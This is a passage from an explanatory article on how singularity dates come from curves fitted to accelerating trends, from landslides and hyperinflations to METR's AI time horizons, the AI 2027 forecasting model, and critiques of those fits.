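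In a harder test, Sornette and colleagues fitted only the second half of each series. The dates for Germany and Hungary hardly moved, but Peru's moved by a few months and Bolivia's by a few years. The researchers concluded that only the German and Hungarian dates were precise.

The method failed for Israel, Brazil and Nicaragua, giving dates between 2020 and 2080 that Sornette and colleagues call unrealistic. The fitted b was below about 0.06, so close to 0 that the inflation rate was growing almost exponentially and the singularity moved decades later. They suspect that prices had already begun to level off near the end of the data. When they fitted the price itself instead of its logarithm, the dates moved to 1988, 1997 and 1992, which are much more plausible, but they admit that these fits have much less predictive power. An Israeli economist in 1985 could not have known which version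 to trust, and the choice changed the date by more than 30 years.

### Zimbabwe's last two years

Only the Zimbabwe date was a real forecast. In early 2008, Szybisz and Szybisz fitted the curve to yearly prices up to 2007 and predicted "a complete economic crash within two years". They also expected US dollars to replace the local currency in some form. By the end of 2008, many people had stopped accepting Zimbabwe dollars. The government allowed everyday business in foreign currencies in January 2009 and suspended the Zimbabwe dollar in April, about three months before the fitted date.

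This is a good result, more than a year ahead, but part of the prediction could have been made without the curve. Zimbabwe's central bank had already confirmed that some farmers would receive US-dollar prices for their crops, and Yugoslavs had switched to German marks during their own hyperinflation. Anyone who knew this history could have guessed that the Zimbabwe dollar would not last much longer, and the curve added the year.

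It was less accurate about the path to that date. It implied inflation of about 5 million percent for 2008, but the official annual rate had already reached 231 million percent by July. In 2009 the economy began to recover once people could use a stable currency, instead of collapsing completely.

The nine-month margin was also too narrow. Szybisz and Szybisz assumed that each inflation figure was accurate to within about 25%. But for 2007 the official figure was about 24,000%, while independent economists estimated between 50,000% and 100,000%. In their tests on Peru, the uncertainty in t_c grew sharply once the assumed error exceeded about 30%, and it extended towards later dates.

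### Why the date can be close without an infinity

In the successful cases, the system fails shortly before the quantity would become infinite, and the exact level at which it fails hardly affects the date. The slope in the worked example reaches 50 mm a day two days before t_c and 500 mm a day about five hours before. An engineer who doesn't know at which of these speeds the slope will collapse is still uncertain about the date by less than two days. Similarly, a government may abandon its currency at any of several very high inflation rates, but if the curve is steep enough, inflation passes through all of them within a short time.

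A fitted date only helps if the acceleration continues, and understanding the mechanism is the best way to judge whether it will. In laboratory tests, materials with many pores or other flaws give useful warning as their cracks join up, while very uniform ones break unpredictably. At Veslemannen, thaw and water drove the movement, so there was reason to expect it to slow again in winter.

Frequent measurement matters because most of the information about t_c comes near the end. The radar data from Stampa gave a velocity every four hours, so the last two days alone contained a dozen values. More readings can also add noise, and *An approach for prospective forecasting of rock slope failure time* (Leinauer, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that high-frequency data often cause problems for existing models. Zimbabwe's forecast used only yearly figures, which makes its accuracy more surprising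 and harder to count on elsewhere.

Many slopes have fallen and several countries have replaced a ruined currency, so a forecaster knows which event to expect near t_c. But a collection of disasters can't show how often an accelerating process slows down before disaster. That requires records of the slopes that didn't fall and the inflations that faded, which studies of failure tend to leave out.

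## What singularity dates come from curves fitted to AI progress?

People who fit singularities to AI progress have a shorter record to work from than those who study slopes or currencies, and no completed earlier cases. The most commonly used data begin in 2019 and cover a few dozen models. The fitted curves have given dates from November 2025 to 2034, and three of those dates have passed without a singularity.

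### The length of task an AI system can finish

Most of these curves use the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed to get a human time for each task. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks. It usually completes the short ones and fails at the long ones, so METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the success rate on that curve is 50%.

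The hours in a system's horizon are the time that people take to do the tasks, and AI systems are usually several times faster. A system with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most work, all the tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check.

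In the original paper, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

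The newest values are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and because METR has to guess how long people would need for many of the longest ones.

Long horizons on METR's tasks do not translate directly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on the tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

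### Five dates from one formula

In August 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong noticed that the doubling times were shrinking and fitted a hyperbola to the horizons:

H = K/(t_c − t)^q

H is the time horizon, and q is 1/b, where b is the feedback exponent. The contributor fixed q at five values and fitted a singularity date for each. The last column shows how long before that date the curve reaches tasks that take a person a month.

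| q | b | Singularity date | From month-long tasks to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

The contributor favoured values of q up to 3 and pointed out that the last of those dates almost coincides with von Foerster's Friday 13 November 2026. The contributor interpreted an infinite horizon as the ability to do any task a professional software engineer can do, and did not predict superintelligence.

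On 6 November 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was still GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, two days after the second date. It warned then that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The third date passed five days before METR published the work-week figure.

### Hours against logarithms

The post reported that even with q at 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. A second contributor checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the original units.

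Fitting the curves to the horizons themselves gave the hyperbola a large advantage, because such a curve only has to pass close to the horizons of the latest models. The earliest models had horizons of a few seconds, so missing those by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error.

With the original code, the total error was 0.209 for the hyperbola with q at 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. When the second contributor fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by the same person gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still higher than the exponential's. Fitting the hyperbola to logarithms instead raised its error to about 6.9. The exponential therefore fit better whether both curves were fitted to the horizons or to their logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction and put it at the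 top of the post.

The second contributor found that a double exponential, which predicts much faster future growth, was almost indistinguishable from the exponential on the existing data. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, had an even smaller error, partly because it had an extra parameter.

### Why the best hyperbola was almost an exponential

In the original post, the fit kept improving as q rose, all the way to q = 40, which was another sign that the singularity was not close.

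Under the growth law, a larger q results from weaker feedback, although the correction attributes it to stronger feedback. When q is 2, b is ½ and each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, but when q is 40, b is 0.025 and each doubling takes only 1.7% less.

As in Johansen and Sornette's fits, a larger q can offset a later singularity date, so that today's growth rate, r, stays the same. Counting time from today, the curve is then

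H = H₀·(1 − r·t/q)^(−q)

where H₀ is today's horizon. As q increases, this approaches the exponential H₀·e^(r·t). Over a period in which the exponential grows by a factor of 1.649, the hyperbola with q = 1 grows by a factor of 2, with q = 5 by 1.694, and with q = 40 by 1.654. Raising q therefore turns the hyperbola into an exponential, and the data favoured that change.

Each step in q also moved the date back by about half a year. If that spacing held up to q = 40, the best-fitting curve would have its singularity in about 2046.

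The contributor had two reasons for preferring a small q. In physics, exponents of this type are usually around 1. The contributor also assumed that once AI could do month-long tasks, it would be able to do tasks of any length within a few months, which ruled out a q much above 3. This assumption came from a remark by a METR researcher, who replied that he had meant something different. The November 2026 date therefore depended on the contributor's limit on q. Without that limit, the fit would have given a date about twenty years later.

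### How the curves did after August 2025

The published dates are enough to reconstruct the five curves, with a month counted as 167 working hours. The table compares four of them, plus the corrected exponential, with METR's later measurements, all in hours.

| Curve | Late Nov 2025 | Early Feb 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.9 | 5.6 | 24 |
| q = 2 | 6.4 | 21 | past its singularity |
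| q = 3 | 5.0 | 10 | past its singularity |
| q = 4 | 4.6 | 8.2 | about 330 |
| q = 5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | about 120 |
| Measured | about 5 (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 (a work week) |

In February 2026 the hyperbola with q = 3 was close to METR's estimate, giving 10 hours against METR's 12, while the exponential gave less than half of METR's figure. But that hyperbola would have reached month-long tasks in late July and infinity in November. By then the exponential was too low by a factor of 1.7, and even the slowest hyperbola in the table was too high by a factor of 3. METR has changed its set of tasks since August 2025, so only the large differences are meaningful.

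Forecasters who relied on a plain exponential also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Two months later she called the forecast much too conservative. The work-week figure is close to the top of her range. Progress was therefore faster than the earlier trend, but the horizon remained finite.

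The shrinking doubling times can still give a singularity date. Between Greenblatt's 135 days in 2025 and the latest 3.6 months, or 110 days, the horizon doubled about four times. If the change was gradual, each doubling took about 5% less time than the last. If that continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into about six years, putting the singularity around 2032.

But this calculation is very fragile. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling times by up to 10%. If the 135 days were 10% too long and the 110 days 10% too short, both would be about 121 days, and there would be no singularity. The acceleration may also have been a single step from one exponential rate to a faster one around 2024, when companies began training models to reason through problems at length.

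The horizons are less certain than the doubling times. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number changes K but not the singularity date, t_c. A bias that grows with task length would move the date. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers.

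Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster while the leading models' horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but they had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

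Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do. A curve can therefore show when the horizon on METR's tasks would become infinite, but its shape alone can't show that general ability is accelerating.

### An S-curve that was too low when it appeared

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from much the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

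The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one on LessWrong. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves and measured both errors on that scale. They acknowledge that the two results are not directly comparable.

Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the best horizons around the time of the inflection point as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the S-curve should level off at about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of about five hours. METR added it to the chart in December 2025, so the curve was already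 too low when Ge and colleagues published it in February.

The paper's main model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities a model gets from training on large amounts of text and one for the gains from reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to have one on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But a horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches only about four hours by July 2026. Months before then, METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so both curves were too low.

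The argument behind the model is stronger than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows an S-curve that takes off as the previous one slows down, their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last technology levels off. Exponential growth then lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The horizons measured in 2026 do not refute this, since they may reflect new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

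METR rejects logistic fits for a related reason: before growth has visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

### An infinity relative to people

Another LessWrong post, from early 2026, proposed a measure that might have a singularity even if METR's does not. METR measures the task length at which an AI system's success rate drops to 50%. People fail at long tasks too, so the post's measure is the task length at which people become more reliable than the AI system.

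METR's success curves have two numbers each. The first, α, expresses the chance of success on a one-minute task, and the second, β, is the amount by which that chance changes with each doubling of task length. (Both are on a logarithmic scale of odds, and β is negative because longer tasks are harder.) If α_h and β_h are the values for people, the two curves cross at a task length H, in minutes, given by

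log₂ H = (α − α_h)/(β_h − β)

For GPT-5, α was 4.1 and β was −0.58, while for METR's human testers they were 2.55 and −0.39. GPT-5 was therefore better on short tasks but lost reliability faster as tasks got longer. With unrounded numbers, the curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours.

If an AI system's β reaches the human value, the denominator becomes zero and H becomes infinite. The system would then be more reliable than the testers at every task length, but its success rate could still be low on long tasks, because the testers' rate would be low too. The infinity comes from the way the measure is built, as does the infinite time between failures of a perfect machine. METR's own 50% horizon can become infinite only if the system's success rate stops falling as tasks get longer, which is a much stronger condition.

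The post compared an exponential with a hyperbola using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The hyperbola scored better for the human-relative horizon, and the exponential scored better for METR's 50% horizon. But the author had left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and warned that the result was sensitive to the choice of data points.

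The dates also depended on the assumptions. The hyperbola put the crossing in about mid-2026, or in 2027 if properly motivated people would have done better than METR's testers. Extending the trend in β as a straight line gave about 2029. If β approaches the human value at a steady rate, as the straight line assumes, the formula makes the logarithm of the horizon a simple hyperbola, so the horizon itself rises far more steeply than the hyperbola in the post.

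Claude Opus 4.5 then came close to an infinite horizon before the predicted date. Its β was within about 0.02 of the human value, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had scored 440 minutes. The author warned against taking the huge number literally and showed that changing one assumption removes it. On METR's curve for people, testers succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same assumption.

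A year later, AI systems were still worse than people at some kinds of work. In its November 2026 tests, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even a system that beats METR's testers on programming tasks of every length may lack skills that those tasks don't measure.

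### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026, the blogger Cam Pedersen published the most precise date. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* gives it to the millisecond, with a countdown. The post is openly a joke, but it demonstrates well how such dates arise because Pedersen explains the method honestly.

Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code that the programming assistant Copilot writes; and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. He fitted each one with a simple hyperbola plus an offset:

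y = k/(t_c − t) + c

For each series, he tried a long list of singularity dates and looked for the best fit. For four of the five, the fit kept improving up to the last date on the list. A hyperbola of this type with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted those series better than any visible curve. The Copilot series had only two points, which a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers can match perfectly for any date.

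Only the count of papers about emergence had a best date within the range, in 2034. When Pedersen left that series out, the date moved to the end of the range. Leaving out any one of the others didn't change the date. After a reader found three errors in the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

Even the count of papers does not show hyperbolic growth. Pedersen dismissed exponentials at the start because they never reach infinity, so he only tested whether the series curved upwards more than a straight line, which an exponential also does. Near the middle of the data, his hyperbola has the same slope and curvature as an exponential with growth rate r if the hyperbola's singularity is 2/r years away. A count that grows steadily by 25% a year would therefore appear to have a singularity about nine years after the middle of the record.

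Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating. The claim about excitement is a fair reading of a series that counts papers about a fashionable topic, but the claim about machines depends on the scales he chose. An exam score can't go above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually. He also fitted the logarithm of text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. METR's horizon rose from about 12 hours to about a work week between February and November 2026, which is not a constant rate in any ordinary sense.

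## Why do some AI forecasting models reach infinity at a finite date?

The singularity dates from curves fitted to METR's time horizons were based on data, with no explanation of why progress should accelerate. Other forecasters build the acceleration into the model. Some derive it from a mechanism, usually AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead assumed in part of its model that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

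### Computers as computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so that twice as many would double it every two years. He then let a fixed yearly budget buy artificial ones:

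dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the budget, and A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years while c stays at 1.

The second equation means that dx/dt = A·c·x. Dividing this by the first equation gives dx/dc = A·c/R, so x rises with the square of c. Putting that back into the first equation gives

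dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term outweighs all the others, and the equation becomes the growth law with b = 1. The community therefore becomes infinite at a finite date for any budget above zero.

A budget of R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff calculated that the model would then reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solving his equation exactly reduces each figure by about 0.1 years. Spending a hundred times less delays the singularity by only about 17 years because human scientists keep making computers cheaper while there are still few artificial scientists.

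Solomonoff also gave rough dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, for which the model reaches infinity in about 2036. This calculation covers only the hardware. He thought the general theory of problem solving needed for the software could be 1 to 50 years away.

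He didn't expect an infinite number of computer scientists, and remarked that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, it reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so using the date of hundredfold growth instead hardly changes the forecast. But by then the price of computing would be halving every two weeks, which is hard to believe because computers have to be manufactured.

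### When does research by AI keep accelerating?

Solomonoff's equations also assume that a community of constant size improves computers by the same percentage every year, forever. In practice, research gets harder. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling chip capacity about every two years (Moore's law) only by using vastly more labour and money.

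Modern models therefore include diminishing returns. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems. The returns parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

With r = 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient, so four times as many researchers are at work. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but they finish it in half the time. With r = 1, there are twice as many researchers for twice the work, so every doubling takes equally long. With r = ½, there are only 1.4 times as many researchers for twice the work, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

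Progress therefore accelerates to a singularity if r is above 1. In terms of the growth law, the feedback exponent for software efficiency is b = 1 − 1/r, and the doubling ratio is

ρ = 2^(1/r − 1)

However high r is, ρ stays above ½, because doubling efficiency can only double the number of researchers. Even with almost no diminishing returns, the model therefore takes about twice the first doubling time to reach infinity.

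Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's earlier model, released with its scenario AI 2027, used crude estimates of r, 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. In the new model's median simulation, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% ρ is below 0.7, which means r is above about 2.

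*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, gives a higher probability, about 60%, that software progress will accelerate after AI takes over the research. That would be in addition to an initial jump to between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The two probabilities measure slightly different things, because the AI Futures Project's 38% counts only improvements in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It leaves out gains from better coding and extra chips.

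| Source of the estimate | r | ρ | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.79 | 1.2 | no singularity |
| Exponential growth | 1 | 1 | no singularity |
| AI 2027, lower value | 1.56 | 0.78 | 4.5 years |
| AI 2027, higher value | 2.77 | 0.64 | 2.8 years |

Within eight months, the same group went from a model that almost always had this singularity to one that usually does not. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste.

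### Machines that also build machines

Extra chips bring in a second feedback, since a richer economy can build more of them. Aghion, Jones and Jones combine the two. In one of their examples, a fixed share of output goes into building machines, and

output = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β·A^φ

A is technology, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers, which is constant. (The second equation leaves out the researchers, whose number is also constant.) If φ is 0, a given research effort always adds the same amount to technology, and if φ is negative, it adds less and less. The economy has a Type II explosion, with infinite output at a finite date, if

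σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ) > 1

The first fraction measures how strongly better technology raises output once the economy has built more machines in response, and the second measures how strongly more machines improve technology. With σ = 1, α = ⅓ and φ = 0, any β above ⅔ produces a singularity, so machines don't have to do all the research or all the production. But if ideas get harder to find much faster, with φ = −2, even a β of 1 produces a singularity only if machines also take over enough of production to raise α above ⅔.

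### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad considers accelerating growth of this kind an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He expects the returns to AI research to diminish too.

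Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out a singularity, though. In one of Thorstad's own examples, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled a little over four times, which gives an r of about 5. If the chips had been doing the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problems. This assumes that the extra research caused the progress, and that chips could have done the work of the engineers and factories too. Drug research has clearly had far lower returns. The outcome depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and for AI software, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

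Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer, because the returns would have to hold up over many doublings and the available estimates come from the few that have already happened. He discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. If the returns, r, were 2 for ten doublings and then dropped to ½, software would still become a thousand times as efficient, but there would be no singularity.

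Experiments also limit progress, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more researchers must share the same chips. If quadrupling the researchers only doubles the pace of research, an r of 1.5 has the same effect as 0.75, and progress slows down. A stricter bottleneck removes the infinity whatever r is. If half the time in a project goes to experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast thinking can at most double the project's speed. Aghion and colleagues make the same argument about the whole economy, where growth may depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

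The AI Futures Project left experiments out of its 2025 model. Including the computing power they need moved the predicted date about a year later.

### Each doubling 10% shorter

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasting model behind it estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Such an AI could do the work of 30 copies of every programmer at a leading AI company, if each copy were as good as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two versions projected the growth of METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, to the point where the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

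The horizon started at 15 minutes, and its first doubling took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a constant doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In the second case, ρ is 0.9 and b is only 0.15, but the doubling times still have a finite sum (4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45), so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. If each is 5% shorter, it takes 80 months, and if each is 15% shorter, 27 months. The difference between 5% and 15% would be almost impossible to see in a handful of noisy doublings, but it moves the date by more than four years.

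By contrast, the starting horizon hardly matters. The table shows the time to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) when the first doubling takes four months.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 months | 38 months |
| 1 minute | 30 months | 53 months |
| 1 second | 35 months | 77 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 40 months | 181 months |

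The first curve puts a system that can handle only 15 nanoseconds of human work, and so can't do anything at all, barely more than a year behind one that can handle 15 minutes. The horizon required for a superhuman coder also has little effect on the forecast date. One forecaster thought it would be 1.5 months and another said 10 years, which is 80 times as long. This disagreement shifts the date by about seven months if each doubling takes less time than the last, compared with more than two years if the doubling time is constant.

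The model then shortened the remaining time again to account for AI systems helping with the research. It also applied this speedup to the constant doublings, so even its "exponential" horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### What the 10% rested on

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. The main complaint was that the forecasters had given so much weight to a curve that was bound to reach infinity within a few years, with little reason to choose it over any other accelerating curve. The original version of the model also treated the 10% as exactly known, although it was among the most influential numbers.

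The physicist supported this by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. In the first, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. In the second, growth sped up more gently and the horizon never reached infinity. Both curves fit the measurements equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

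Running the model backwards also showed that its formula for AI's help to researchers implied at least 60% faster progress in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The physicist noticed that a widely shared graph described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. One of the forecasters confirmed that the model had not produced that graph.

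A reader tried starting the simulation at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the runs used constant doubling times and so took much longer from such a low start.

The forecasters paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, the older models existed well before their release dates, and past progress was slower than the graph suggests. Their next version allowed the 10% to vary. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged their critics to build something better.

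The physicist declined, and recommended plans that would work whatever the date turned out to be. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the date is unknowable, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide this year how urgent the matter is. The critique shows that the data could not support the curve, but it doesn't show that the forecast was too early.

The AI Futures Project later found larger errors itself. The old model implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, so an AI that doubled the pace of research would double it permanently. A bug also exaggerated the help from AI in the years before a superhuman coder. With its parameters at their median values, the old model gave January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The new model gave December 2031. About two of the five years between January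 2027 and December 2031 came from a lower estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research. The rest came from new parameter values, slower growth in chips and staff, and the computing power that experiments need.

### Can a time horizon be infinite?

The forecasters had another reason to expect a singularity in the time horizon, one that doesn't depend on AI doing research. If an AI system matches skilled people on tasks of every length, there is no length at which it becomes better to hire a person, so the system's horizon is infinite. If such a system will one day exist, the horizon must go from finite to infinite on some date, which an exponential curve can't do because it is finite at every date.

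A measure of a system can go to infinity without anything about the system itself being infinite. One commenter on METR's results gave the example of measuring chess programs by how long a grandmaster has to think about each move to beat them. That figure would have risen steadily for decades and then gone to infinity soon after Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, even though the programs' playing strength would show no jump.

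Another argument is that later doublings in task length require fewer new skills. Going from ten-minute tasks to day-long tasks requires many, such as planning and keeping track of what is finished, but going from one-year tasks to ten-year tasks probably requires few. If AI systems pick up the missing skills at a steady rate, the later doublings should go faster. This is plausible for people, but AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer complete records of year-long projects than of short exercises, so the last few skills might take the longest to learn.

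The argument from matching people works only if the horizon compares AI systems with people. METR's 50% horizon does not, and it can stay finite even for an extremely capable system. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of tasks that would take a person a million years. It would complete ten of these in a row about 90% of the time, and 69 in a row about half the time, so its 50% horizon would be about 69 million years.

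If a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon in METR's measure is 0.69 divided by that rate. The horizon therefore becomes infinite only if the mistake rate reaches exactly zero. If the rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, and growth is exponential forever. If the rate instead falls by the same amount each month, it reaches zero on a finite date, and the horizon follows a simple hyperbola. Engineers usually reduce errors by a percentage, so exponential growth seems the more natural guess, unless systems learn to catch and repair every mistake before it ruins the task.

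Faulty tasks can hide an infinite time horizon or produce one. Suppose that every 100 hours of task length brings a 10% chance that an ambiguity or bug makes the task impossible. A perfect system would then have a 50% horizon of about 660 hours and an 80% horizon of about 210 hours, and the trend would flatten there however good AI became. But if 10% of tasks are faulty at every length, a perfect system scores 90% at every length, so its 50% and 80% horizons are infinite and it has no 95% horizon.

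One of the AI 2027 forecasters guessed that a flawless set of tasks would give human-level systems an infinite horizon, but was not confident, because small errors add up over very long tasks. A METR researcher replied that METR could change the curve it fits if faulty tasks became a problem. Whether the horizon goes to infinity would then depend partly on which curve METR chose.

METR also times only successful human attempts, which complicates the comparison with people. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed, so it isn't a task that mathematicians can generally do in seven years. An AI system that succeeded at half of all such tasks would probably be better than any person. AI may therefore match people at everything at a finite horizon on METR's scale, which exponential growth could reach.

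Even where the argument works, it gives no date. It shows that the horizon must eventually leave its exponential path, not that it has started to, and the departure could be a sudden jump instead of a smooth acceleration. Accepting the argument can even make a forecast later, because someone who thought a one-year horizon was enough for human-level AI now has to add the time it takes to get from one year to infinity.

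### Later forecasts rely less on the infinity

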